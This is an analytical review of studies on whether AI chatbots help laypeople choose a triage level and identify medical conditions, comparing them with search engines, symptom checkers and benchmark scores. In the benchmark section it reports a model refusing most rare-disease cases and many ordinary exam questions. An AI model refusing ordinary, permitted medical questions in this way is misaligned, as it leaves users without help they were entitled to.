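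News coverage and the university's own announcement didn't clearly separate the trial's two outcomes, choosing a triage level and identifying conditions. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes the chatbots as no better than Google on either outcome. That is accurate for triage, but chatbot users did worse than people using Google at identifying conditions. In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Rebecca Payne, the GP who led the medical side of the trial, warns that asking a model about symptoms "can be dangerous". Some of the conversations support this. But the trial doesn't show that people who ask a chatbot make more dangerous choices than people who search the web, because both groups chose the wrong triage level equally often.

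### Where the right answers got lost

In the trial, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when tested alone, but only about 69% of the time in conversations with users. Only about a third of users included a relevant condition in their own answers, roughly 35 points below the rate at which the chatbots had named one.

How well a chatbot did without users was a poor guide to how often it mentioned a relevant condition in conversation, and to how many relevant conditions its users then named. Llama 3 did best on its own and Command R+ did worst, but Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation. Its users then named the fewest relevant conditions of any group, an average of about 0.4 each, compared with about 0.6 in the control group.

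The second loss occurred partly because users struggled to tell good suggestions from bad ones. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the list. If users had picked at random from the chatbots' suggestions, about 34% of their choices would have been right, so their own judgment added little.

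The length of the lists may exaggerate the losses somewhat. One match was enough for a correct answer, so a longer list was more likely to score. Users named little more than one condition each, whereas the models working alone were asked for all the relevant conditions and could list any number. If the correct answer is gallstones, a user who reads "this could be gallstones or indigestion" and writes down only "indigestion" is marked wrong, even if they later see a doctor who considers both. But list length can't explain why the control group did better, since the same scoring rule applied to everyone's final answers.

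### Inside the conversations

To see what went wrong, the researchers read 30 randomly chosen conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed to identify the condition. In seven of those 16, the user later mentioned more symptoms, either unprompted or because the chatbot asked.

One user given the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, and the chatbot suggested indigestion. The scenario also included the pain's location and frequency, which would have pointed to gallstones, but the user left them out, apparently not realizing that they mattered.

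The researchers found that about half of the first messages in a sample of 30 were incomplete, though the sample is small enough that the true share could be anywhere from about 36% to 70%. The Star goes further than this evidence when it reports that about half the time, the mistakes appeared to be the user's fault. An incomplete first message is not obviously the user's error. Patients often give doctors incomplete accounts, and doctors ask for the missing details. Bean told the newspaper that chatbots should do the same and that users should not have to craft the perfect question.

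The chatbots also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model started with a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones after the user supplied more detail. In two others, it wrote almost entirely about a single term that wasn't central to the case ("pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other). In one conversation, a model gave an incomplete US phone number and also advised calling Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number, although the participants lived in the UK.

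Users also had different ideas of what a chatbot is for. Several mainly asked narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which gave the model little chance to suggest anything else. One held back information on purpose and later used it to check the chatbot's suggestions. Two seem to have judged the advice by how it was presented, and one of them said that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

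In some conversations, users reached the right conclusion despite an early mistake. In one about kidney stones, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms at first, but the user corrected it. Laypeople can therefore correct a chatbot, at least when they can spot the mistake without medical training.

### Two messages about a bleed in the brain

In the trial's best-known example, two people given the subarachnoid hemorrhage scenario described their symptoms to GPT-4o. One reported a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down, and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended rest in a dark room, fluids and over-the-counter painkillers. The other reported a sudden headache that was the worst ever, a stiff neck, and being unable to stand the light. GPT-4o told this person to go to the emergency room or call an ambulance.

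The Bean and colleagues paper notes that only the second person said the headache had come on suddenly. A sudden, extremely severe headache is the classic sign of this kind of bleed, so a doctor would also have reacted more strongly to the second message. The researchers nevertheless describe the messages as very similar, and Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports senior author Adam Mahdi's view that nobody knows why such subtle changes altered the response so much.

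The advice to the first person was still wrong. A terrible headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can mean meningitis, as GPT-4o's reply to the second person noted. Those symptoms were reason enough for concern, but the first person got a reassuring explanation and no questions. The user had no way of knowing that a single missing word mattered, and a question about how the headache started would have brought out that detail.

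Riddle reports that the chatbot told this person to take aspirin, which would have been even worse advice because aspirin can worsen bleeding, but the messages printed in The Star mention only over-the-counter pain relief.

### Do trained users do better?

If the difficulty is knowing what to tell the chatbot and which suggestions to believe, people with medical training should benefit more from it. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a trial in which 68 medical students diagnosed cases of joint and immune diseases. Students with a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one.

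Besides training, the choice of cases may also explain such a large benefit. One case was granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, which none of the students without a model diagnosed correctly, compared with 85.3% of those who had one. The Oxford scenarios were mostly about common illnesses, which participants could often recognize themselves or look up on the NHS website. A chatbot can help more when people couldn't otherwise identify the illness, and Bean and colleagues accept that their results might have been different for rare diseases.

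In a randomized study reported in *First, do NOHARM* (2025), even doctors who had AI help with clinical consultations often left out its valuable recommendations, and they scored lower than many AI systems did alone. If they had included those recommendations, the combined answers would have scored higher than either the doctors or the AI. So more medical knowledge would probably help users, but they would still ignore some good advice.

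### Would newer chatbots change the result?

The most common objection to the Oxford trial is that its models are out of date. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that the company had phased out GPT-4o and that current models answer health questions significantly better. According to the company's data, current models are also about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question.

Better medical knowledge in the models could hardly have helped much with identifying conditions, since the models alone already scored nearly 95%. More follow-up questions might help a good deal, because incomplete information was one of the main problems. The company's figure is hard to interpret because asking six times as often could still mean asking rarely if the older model almost never asked. Better questions also wouldn't necessarily help users choose among the chatbot's suggestions, and the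 larger loss occurred at that step.

The models were much worse at triage. Even if every participant had copied the model's answer, they would have been right only 56.3% of the time, about 13 points better than the control group. With Llama 3, the gain would have been about 6 points. Danielle Bitterman of Mass General Brigham, who studies how patients interact with AI, told the New York Times that models are probably weak at triage because they are trained mainly on textbooks and case reports and have little exposure to the open-ended decisions that doctors learn to make in practice. Newer models may not have fixed this, as Kopka and colleagues found no steady improvement in triage across 22 OpenAI models.

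Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on what models can do. They leave open whether better models would help real users or only widen the gap between the knowledge a model contains and what users get from it.

Search engines have also changed since the trial. In 2024, few search pages showed AI-written summaries, so the control group mostly read ordinary web pages. If the researchers repeated the trial now, with newer chatbots and the same instructions, many people in the control group would also read AI-written answers, which alone might shrink the difference between the groups.

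### Paid participants with imaginary symptoms

The participants received £2.25 each to read about someone else's symptoms. Ethan Goh of Stanford told the New York Times that people may use chatbots differently for their own health. They might write more, ask more questions and read the replies more carefully. A person in pain can also answer if a chatbot asks whether the pain spreads to the shoulder, whereas a participant has to look for the answer in the text.

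But participants also had an advantage over someone at home, because they could look at a doctor's description of the symptoms while they typed. It is hard to tell which effect is larger. The control group did the same artificial task for the same pay, so low motivation alone can't explain why they named more relevant conditions than chatbot users did, unless careless people get less from a chatbot than from a search engine.

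The British setting may have helped the control group a little. The researchers based their scenarios on guidance from NICE, the UK body that sets national clinical standards, and the triage levels follow the structure of the NHS. The NHS website is written for British patients choosing between these services, whereas the chatbots sometimes had no information about which country the user was in. In a country without such a website, the chatbots might have compared better with the control group.

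Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, told heise that comparing users with the models "alone" is somewhat misleading, because people with experience of language models probably wrote the prompts for the models. The researchers gave the models the text of the scenario and the same two questions that participants had to answer, so the models' main advantage was probably the completeness of the text rather than skillful prompting. Schmid is right that a real patient could never supply such a description, so even better users couldn't be expected to reach the models' score of 94.9%. This affects how to interpret the gap between models and users, but not the comparison with the control group.

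Technical problems and dropouts are unlikely to explain the result. The researchers replaced 98 people because a model failed to respond, and another 101 dropped out after starting the main part of the study. The dropouts were spread fairly evenly, with 20 to 30 in each group. The researchers registered their plan for the human trial in advance, but added the tests of the models alone later.

Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, told Riddle that the advice from these tools is "substantially better than nothing", and better than what a second cousin would say. The Oxford trial doesn't contradict this, because everyone in it had some source of help. But it offers no evidence that people who can't get a doctor's appointment would make better decisions about where to seek care if they switched from a search engine to a chatbot.

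### The Chinese trial of DeepSeek

A much larger trial could help settle the question, but its results don't appear to have been published. Researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan enrolled 6,360 adults in mainland China and compared DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, with ordinary search engines such as Baidu. They finished collecting data on July 1, 2025, but seventeen months later the only public record of the trial seems to be its registry entry, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*.

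As in Levine and Mehrotra's experiment with internet searches, each participant gave possible diagnoses and a triage level for one of 48 vignettes before and after using a tool. With two groups, the researchers can measure how much each tool changed people's answers and whether one helped more than the other. They also gave the vignettes to 33 experienced doctors and to four models on their own, including the two versions of DeepSeek that participants used. If the two groups are about equal in size, the trial should detect a difference as small as roughly 3 percentage points, about half the smallest difference the Oxford trial could detect between two of its groups.

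The trial's late registration is a reason for caution when its results come out. The researchers first submitted the entry on November 17, 2025, four and a half months after they had finished collecting data, according to Syfrah (2025), a website that republishes trial records. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing their main outcomes after seeing the results, which it can't do if they register after collecting the data.

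The researchers also excluded people who finished in under three minutes in the search group, but in under six in the DeepSeek group. Using a chatbot may well take longer, so some difference is understandable. But if quick participants tend to be careless, the higher cutoff would remove more careless people from the DeepSeek group and make the chatbot look better than it is. An analysis of everyone who was randomly assigned would show how much these exclusions affected the results.

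### Other trials

A smaller trial in Berlin, reported in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, also found no improvement in triage among people who used ChatGPT. Their accuracy was 54.8% before they used it and 54.2% afterwards.

Several larger trials have used more recent chatbots, but they compare one chatbot with another. *SymptomAI* (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users in the United States to one of five versions of a symptom-assessment chatbot, partly to test whether instructions to ask follow-up questions make its list of possible diagnoses more accurate. Asking follow-up questions is a sensible way to deal with incomplete messages, but every participant had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether people would have done just as well with a search engine.

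*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) has the same limitation. The researchers offered the study to 5,960 US adults through the Google Health app and compared two chatbots designed to prepare people for a doctor's appointment with a chatbot that had minimal instructions. Clinicians rated the appointment chatbots' conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient, and about equally safe. Users of those chatbots also felt prepared and confident about what to ask more often. These results are useful for someone who already has an appointment, but they don't show whether the chatbots help people choose the right level of care.

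One field experiment did include patients without a chatbot. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), Chen, Li and colleagues randomly gave some patients at a Chinese hospital access to a chatbot before they saw a doctor. The others received usual care, according to Chen's registry entry. The chatbot routinely warned against medication, especially antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without such warnings. Patients with access to it received fewer prescriptions and more tests. The effect was stronger with doctors who were receptive to patients' views and with those who usually prescribed a lot.

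So a chatbot can affect a patient's care, even though many of the Oxford participants didn't pass on its suggestions. But prescription and testing rates alone can't show whether patients got the right treatment. Fewer antibiotics may be an improvement if the doctors were overprescribing, and more tests may be a waste if patients didn't need them. Patients with access to the chatbot were also less satisfied and less likely to follow their doctor's advice. Chen and colleagues see this as a shift in authority from doctors to patients, which could lead patients to refuse good prescriptions as well as bad ones.

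## Does a symptom checker help people more than a chatbot does?

In the Berlin trial where ChatGPT did not improve people's triage, a second group saw advice from the symptom checker Ada, and their accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5%.

Kopka's team ran the trial, published in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, over three days in March 2024 with 600 people living in Germany. Each participant read one of 27 cases, drawn from the team's collection of Reddit posts, and chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and self-care. The survey software randomly assigned 301 of them to see Ada's advice on the case and 299 to see ChatGPT's, and everyone then chose again.

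The paper gives percentages, from which the counts in the table follow.

| Correct choices | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergencies | 14 of 22 (63.6%) | 18 of 22 (81.8%) | 15 of 22 (68.2%) | 20 of 22 (90.9%) |
| Non-emergencies | 130 of 157 (82.8%) | 131 of 157 (83.4%) | 129 of 154 (83.8%) | 132 of 154 (85.7%) |
| Self-care | 16 of 122 (13.1%) | 45 of 122 (36.9%) | 20 of 123 (16.3%) | 10 of 123 (8.1%) |
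| All cases | 160 of 301 (53.2%) | 194 of 301 (64.5%) | 164 of 299 (54.8%) | 162 of 299 (54.2%) |

The Ada group gained 34 correct answers, 29 of them on self-care cases. The ChatGPT group gained eight on the more urgent cases but lost ten on self-care, so its total barely changed. Ada's advantage therefore came almost entirely from showing people they could stay at home. Ada doesn't seem to have led people to skip appointments they needed, since accuracy on non-emergencies stayed the same.

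For emergencies the trial says very little. Only 22 people in each group read one, and chance could explain the improvement in both groups.

The size of Ada's benefit also depends on the mix of cases. About 41% of participants read a self-care case, while 29% of the cases in the full Reddit set were self-care cases. With the full set's mix and the same accuracy at each level, Ada's benefit would have been about 8 percentage points instead of 11, and ChatGPT's would still have been zero.

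### What the trial did not compare

Participants saw a results screen and never used either tool. Three researchers had separately entered each case into Ada, and participants saw the result that most of the researchers got. For ChatGPT, the researchers pasted in the whole case and asked how urgent it was and whether to see a doctor.

This setup avoids one of the main problems in the Oxford trial, where users often left out important symptoms. ChatGPT had the full description in Berlin and its advice still didn't help, so incomplete messages can't fully explain chatbots' poor results. But the setup also removes much of what happens at home, where people may misunderstand some of Ada's many questions or give up partway through, and can ask ChatGPT to explain what it meant.

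The trial compared one strong symptom checker, Ada, with one chatbot from early 2024. Kopka's team picked Ada because it had done well in earlier tests, and it was right about 19 of the 27 cases (70%). Many checkers in the review by Kopka and colleagues were less accurate, so a weaker one might not have helped anyone. The team doesn't know whether people would notice if most of a checker's advice were wrong.

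A newer chatbot could do better or worse, since later OpenAI models varied widely on the same Reddit collection.

The trial used only three triage levels, and "see a doctor" covered everything from a same-day visit to a routine appointment a month later. The results therefore can't show whether either tool helps people decide how soon to go. Ada's advice helped more than ChatGPT's, but the trial had no group that used a search engine, so it can't show whether Ada helps more than what people would otherwise do.

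The participants weren't typical patients. Their average age was about 31, more than half had a university degree, and they earned €0.53 for about four minutes' work, plus €0.06 if their final answer was right. About three-quarters had never used a symptom checker, so the Ada group's improvement doesn't depend on previous practice with one.

### How people weigh the advice

After seeing the advice, 73% of the Ada group and 83% of the ChatGPT group kept their first choice of care. In the ChatGPT group, 39 people switched to more urgent care and 11 to less urgent care, compared with 32 and 48 in the Ada group.

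Most people who were right at first kept their answer after seeing a wrong recommendation (21 of 29 in the Ada group and 22 of 36 in the ChatGPT group). The paper's figures for people who were wrong at first and then saw good advice are inconsistent, so it is unclear how often good advice changed someone's mind.

The team also interviewed 24 people between November 2023 and January 2024 to find out how people reach these decisions. Unlike the trial's participants, the interviewees used Ada or ChatGPT themselves while thinking aloud. They were friends, relatives and acquaintances of the interviewers, so the interviews can be used to identify possible explanations but not to estimate how common each one is.

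Some people trusted their own judgment and saw no need for a tool. One thought the swelling in a case was probably water retention and would have consulted "not […] the internet and no AI either". This fits the earlier finding that laypeople felt certain about most of their wrong answers.

Several interviewees trusted Ada because they knew it was an approved medical device and assumed its medical data must be reliable. They had more doubts about ChatGPT, whose data seemed too general to them. One called Ada "a database that doesn't lie", which is too generous, because much of a checker's knowledge can come from experts' estimates.

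But ChatGPT could regain that trust by responding to what the person had written. One interviewee liked that it took account of details such as how long a lump had been there. Another said it was "as if you were talking to a real person". People discounted generic answers. One complained that it began by recommending an appointment if the symptoms were new or getting worse, although the description had already covered that. Users can't judge from this whether the advice is correct, because a chatbot can give wrong advice in a very personal tone.

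Ada also showed how many people with similar symptoms had each condition it suggested, for example 4 in 100. Interviewees found this helpful and wished ChatGPT did the same. They felt that neither tool explained well enough how it had reached its advice.

Interviewees generally made the final decision themselves. They compared the advice with their own experience and accepted it easily if the two matched. If not, some looked for another source, while others gave up and decided to see a doctor quickly. One interviewee had been fairly sure that a case wasn't urgent until ChatGPT listed the most serious possible diagnoses first. This person still thought those diagnoses could be ruled out, but felt confused and leaned toward more urgent care.

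That reaction may explain some of the ten correct self-care answers that the ChatGPT group lost. A long list of possible causes can make people more likely to see a doctor even if they don't believe most of it.

### Does a clear urgency label explain Ada's advantage?

Ada ends by listing one to five possible conditions and recommending how urgently to seek care, according to *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker*. A chatbot often spreads its recommendation over several paragraphs. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* notes that ChatGPT and Gemini needed fewer questions than NHS 111 online but that their recommendations were sometimes unclear. Perhaps Ada helped more because people could quickly see what it recommended.

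The Berlin trial can't test this hypothesis because the two tools differed in content as well as format. The simpler explanation is that Ada was right more often about self-care. In the earlier test on the full Reddit set, the five chatbots were almost always wrong about self-care. If ChatGPT's answers in the trial were similar, participants with a self-care case had almost no good advice to follow, however clearly it was written.

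Making a model choose from a short list of answers doesn't fix its advice. Kopka and Feufel made ten OpenAI models answer with one of three labels, and with the standard prompt the models were still wrong about most self-care cases. Harada restricted a model to ten fixed actions, and it still recommended less urgent care than needed in nearly every urgent case.

A clearer answer may still help somewhat. In *CARE-Bench*, a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented improved the advice of ten of 11 models. But the instructed models often recommended care too early. When they should have asked for more information, they did so only 33.5% of the time. A vague message about dizziness, for example, calls for a question because a confident diagnosis at that point would be a guess.

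Researchers could test the hypothesis by giving one group ChatGPT's full reply and another group only the recommendation from that reply. Nobody seems to have published such a trial. The existing evidence favors correct content over clear format as the main reason for Ada's advantage.

### Prompts modeled on human decisions

If the problem is what a chatbot says, developers can try to make it reason or ask questions more like a good symptom checker. The easiest way is to change its instructions.

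Kopka and Feufel based their prompts on two theories of how people make decisions with incomplete information. The prompt described earlier, in which a model is instructed to compare each case with typical ones, comes from recognition-primed decision-making. Another comes from data-frame theory, in which people start with a rough interpretation and revise or drop it when the facts don't fit.

The data-frame prompt helped almost as much as the recognition prompt, raising overall accuracy to 66.7%. Most of the gain from both prompts came from self-care cases. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these cases rose from 0% to 43.8% with the recognition prompt.

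But a model that reassures more people may also reassure some who need emergency care. With the standard prompt, every model recognized both emergencies every time. With the data-frame prompt, GPT-4.1 missed an emergency in 4 of 20 answers, though all 20 concerned the same two cases.

The prompts also didn't help GPT-5.2, one of the newest models tested. Its accuracy stayed between 52% and 58% in all conditions, and it almost never recommended self-care. Kopka and Feufel suspect that this version tends to recommend professional care and that prompting can't change this. A company that relied on such a prompt would have to test it again with every new model.

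The cases in this experiment came from real people, but no users took part, so it doesn't show whether better advice would have led to better decisions.

A chatbot can also ask for details before it answers. Sayres, Hao and colleagues built such a chatbot for *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025). In a randomized, blinded study, participants rated it as more helpful and more relevant to their concerns than an ordinary chatbot. This is encouraging, because the questions might have annoyed people, but the ratings don't measure whether people chose better care.

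### Chatbots that follow a flowchart

A more thorough approach uses the model for the conversation and a fixed medical protocol to determine the advice. In *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) built such a system from 100 flowcharts in the American Medical Association's 2011 family medical guide. It is essentially a rule-based symptom checker that accepts free text.

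The system takes the user's age, sex and main complaint and searches for the best flowchart. It then presents the chart's yes-or-no questions one at a time. A language model interprets each reply, and the system repeats the question if the answer is unclear, for example if someone writes "maybe" or changes the subject. Each chart ends with a recommendation, such as self-care or a visit to a doctor. The chatbot looks up the flowcharts, so doctors can edit one without retraining the model. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbot helps guide patients on when to seek care* incorrectly describes the chatbot as trained on them.

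The system picked the right flowchart for 84.66% of 2,000 opening messages. A simpler search had the right one among its top three results 95.29% of the time. The system handled 99.10% of 37,200 replies acceptably, including those where it asked again because its confidence was low.

The 99% figure is for a single reply, and errors add up over a conversation. If a chart takes five questions and errors are independent, the system would handle all five correctly about 96% of the time. Including the chance of picking the wrong chart lowers that to about 81%. This is a rough estimate, because a wrong chart can still lead to the right triage level. Liu and colleagues didn't score the final triage level, so the true figure is unknown.

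Language models also wrote all the opening messages and replies, so the system has been tested only in simulated conversations. Real patients may describe two problems at once, and the system already had trouble when a message mentioned related symptoms such as chest pain and shortness of breath.

### A system built on nurses' telephone guidelines

Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, reported much higher triage accuracy with a similar idea. Their system uses 314 guidelines that nurses follow when advising callers. Each guideline lists questions under every triage level, from calling an ambulance down to home care. For instance, one question is whether the patient is vomiting blood, with an exception for a few streaks that appeared only once.

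The model reads a written note about the caller, selects a guideline and answers all its questions with yes or no. The program, not the model, then chooses the most urgent level with a "yes" answer. A nurse can check which question determined that level.

On 566 invented cases, the system was right 95% of the time, compared with 47% for the same model without the guidelines. With the guidelines, over-triage fell from 44% to 2% and under-triage from 10% to 4%. The 47% understates the model's accuracy, because it had to choose from a long list of detailed recommendations. When it chose among broad levels of urgency instead, it was right 67% of the time.

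Most of the improvement came from the guideline's content. When the researchers pasted the selected guideline into the prompt and let the model choose a level freely, it was 90% accurate. Web searches raised accuracy only from 47% to 50%, so access to medical information in general wasn't enough.

But the test strongly favored the system, because the guidelines' publisher wrote each case to test one question in one guideline. Janiszewski and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular. Accuracy was far lower on cases from other researchers, at 58% on 37 of the Harvard vignettes and 41% on 43 of the vignettes from Levine and Mehrotra's research. Clinical experts said many of these cases contained too little detail to apply the guidelines without asking another question.

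The system can't ask questions. It has been tested only on finished notes, not on real or simulated conversations, and it assumes that any symptom missing from the note is absent. That may be reasonable when a trained nurse wrote the note. But a layperson with a terrible headache who forgets to mention a stiff neck would get the same advice as someone whose neck is fine. Janiszewski and colleagues are developing a version that can mark an answer as unknown and ask the caller about it.

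## Why do benchmark scores not predict results with real users?

Most medical benchmarks score a model's answer to a problem that someone else has already described. People at home have to decide what to tell the chatbot, understand its reply and act on it, and any of these steps can go wrong. Bean and colleagues compared their participants' results with the same models' exam scores and found them largely unrelated. They also reran the trial with a language model simulating the participants. The simulated results weakly predicted real participants' triage choices and did not predict the conditions they named.

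### Exam questions

MedQA, the most widely used medical question-answering benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. A question might describe a 20-year-old man with a severe headache that began suddenly an hour ago, a stiff neck and eyes that hurt in the light. The model would have to choose between migraine, tension headache, sinusitis and subarachnoid hemorrhage.

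A benchmark question includes a detail like "suddenly" because the answer depends on it. In the Oxford trial, one person left that detail out, and GPT-4o suggested resting in a dark room. The answer options also help the model, because it only has to recognize the right diagnosis.

Current models have almost no room left to improve on MedQA. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested four models on MedQA's 1,273 questions and on harder sets, including MedXpertQA and RareBench. MedXpertQA contains specialist exam questions. In RareBench, models must use a list of a patient's features to name ten possible rare diseases, ranked by likelihood, without answer choices.

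| | MedQA | MedXpertQA (text) | RareBench, correct disease first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 54.6% | 27.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.3% | 50.5% | 20.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.0% | 52.7% | 27.4% |
| Claude Fable 5, all questions | 79.7% | 57.7% | 0.4% |
| Claude Fable 5, answered questions only | 96.6% | 66.1% | – |

GPT-5 scores 96% on MedQA but only 28% on RareBench. RareBench tests rare diseases, which are harder to diagnose, and it offers no answer options. These results don't show how much each factor contributes to the lower score.

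Fable 5 has two rows because it refused to answer 17% of the MedQA questions and 99% of the RareBench cases. Most of the MedQA refusals were on basic science questions. The other three models all answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong, so question difficulty explains little of its low overall score. A refusal also affects a patient differently from a wrong answer, because someone who gets no answer knows to look elsewhere.

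### Graded conversations

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 as a test closer to real use. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped build it. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a language model wrote most of the test's 5,000 health conversations from situations that doctors had listed. Others came from doctors' attempts to expose models' weaknesses and from common health searches.

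The model being tested writes only the next reply in each conversation. Another model, GPT-4.1, then checks the reply against criteria that doctors wrote for that conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, according to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026). The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

Suppose a message describes a sudden, severe headache, and the doctors' criteria give 10 points for recommending emergency care now, 6 for asking about other symptoms and 4 for plain language, but subtract 8 for suggesting that the person wait. A plainly worded reply that recommends emergency care without asking anything earns 14 of 20 points, or 70%. If it suggests waiting instead, it earns −4 points, or −20%. The first reply would still score 70% if a real user skimmed it and didn't seek care.

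OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports these scores for its September model and the one before it:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (1,000 difficult conversations) | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus (criteria that several doctors validated) | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional (tasks for clinicians) | 60.5 | 64.7 |

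A safe reply can lose points for being incomplete, so a score of 58 doesn't mean that 42% of the advice is wrong. OpenAI thinks scores on the main test are approaching a "noise ceiling", above which differences between models would mostly reflect noise in the test.

These scores include an adjustment for length, because a longer reply has more chances to meet the criteria. GPT-5.5's replies on HealthBench Professional averaged 3,818 characters, and the adjustment lowered its score from 57.2 to 51.8. Length may matter even more to laypeople, because a reply that lists many possible conditions can score higher but leave the reader less sure what to do.

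Automatic grading adds some uncertainty. The Decoder reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other, but doctors don't always agree. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues had two models convert free-text advice into triage levels, the models agreed on only 13 of 24 answers in a deliberately difficult sample.

OpenAI now recommends HealthBench Professional for tracking progress, partly because gains on it have predicted gains in the company's other internal tests. This doesn't show that it predicts results with patients. The Professional version is also less relevant to self-diagnosis, because it tests how well models help clinicians, who know which facts to provide. Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* reports that doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7 on it,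 while GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's product for clinicians scored 59.0. OpenAI built the benchmark and tested its own models on it.

### Exam scores and the Oxford participants

Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions that mentioned conditions relevant to their ten scenarios. For each scenario, they compared each model's score on the relevant questions with the accuracy of the people who had used that model. The three models and ten scenarios gave 30 pairs of scores for each outcome.

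The models usually scored at least 60% on the exam questions, roughly the passing score for a human. Their exam scores were higher than their users' accuracy at identifying conditions in all 30 pairs, and higher than their users' accuracy at triage in 26. In several pairs, the model answered more than 80% of the exam questions correctly, but fewer than 20% of its users' answers were right.

MedQA scores were largely uncorrelated with users' results, so a developer couldn't have used them to predict which scenarios would give people trouble. The gap between the two is weaker evidence, because choosing from a list is easier than naming a condition.

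However, the MedQA questions matched the scenarios only roughly. A question that mentions pneumonia may ask which antibiotic to prescribe, and answering it has little to do with recognizing the illness at home. The tinnitus scenario had only six matching questions, so one answer could change the model's score by about 17 percentage points. MedQA also wasn't designed to test the choice between calling an ambulance and waiting for a routine appointment.

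The models' scores were all high and close together, which may also have hidden a relationship between scores and users' results. If every model has enough medical knowledge to identify a condition, differences in that knowledge can't explain why some users name it and others don't. Medical knowledge could still matter a great deal when comparing these models with one that fails the exam.

The Oxford team did not test HealthBench, which came out after they had collected their data. According to a chart from OpenAI, GPT-4o, the strongest of their three models on triage, scored 32.0 on HealthBench and 0.0 on HealthBench Hard, while GPT-5 with reasoning scored 67.2 and 46.2. These figures can't be compared with the length-adjusted ones above. A defender of benchmarks could argue that HealthBench would have predicted GPT-4o's poor results with users. If so, people using GPT-5 should do clearly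 better on the Oxford scenarios, which a new trial could test.

GPT-4o scored 88.7 on HealthBench Consensus, a version of HealthBench that covers critical behavior such as referring people to emergency care. But in the Oxford trial, most answers from GPT-4o users had the wrong triage level. The benchmark and the trial measure different things, but someone who saw only the benchmark score would expect users to do much better.

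### Simulated patients

A simulated patient might capture some of what exam questions leave out, because it has to describe symptoms in a conversation. Bean and colleagues gave GPT-4o a scenario and told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, use everyday words and not invent symptoms. The simulated patient talked to one of the three chatbots, then answered the same two questions as the human participants. The team ran each scenario ten times with each chatbot, for a total of 300 conversations.

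The simulated patients chose the right triage level 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with under 44.2% and under 34.5% for the human chatbot users. Their triage score was almost the same as the 56.3% the models scored when given the whole scenario. This suggests that the simulated patients passed on most of the important facts and followed the advice, while many people did neither.

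The simulated patients also varied far less than people. In 26 of the 30 pairings of a chatbot and a scenario, they got the triage level right either every time or never. Running the same model ten times with the same instructions can't reproduce the differences between ten people. Telling a model that it has no medical knowledge also doesn't remove that knowledge, so it may still recognize which symptoms matter.

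To test whether the simulation could at least predict which scenarios people would find hard, the researchers fitted a straight line for each chatbot, relating people's accuracy on each scenario to that of the simulated patients. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated accuracy was ten points higher, people's accuracy was also ten points higher, on average. The slope for triage with GPT-4o was 0.33, so ten more points in simulation predicted only 3.3 more points with people.

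| Slope (95% confidence interval) | Triage | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 (0.08 to 0.58) | −0.01 (−0.35 to 0.33) |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 (0.00 to 0.62) | −0.17 (−0.46 to 0.12) |
| Command R+ | 0.20 (−0.18 to 0.58) | −0.01 (−0.52 to 0.50) |

The intervals are wide because each line is based on only ten scenarios. For GPT-4o, ten more points in simulation could correspond to between 0.8 and 5.8 more points with people. But none of the six intervals includes a slope of 1, so the results rule out a one-to-one match.

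Despite the low slope, a developer could use the simulated triage scores to find difficult cases, but not to estimate how many people would get them right. Most of the scores were either 0% or 100%, so a slope of 0.33 means, roughly, that real people were right 33 percentage points more often in scenarios the simulated patients always solved than in those they never solved. For conditions, the simulated scores showed no sign of predicting even which cases were difficult.

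### Are newer simulated users more realistic?

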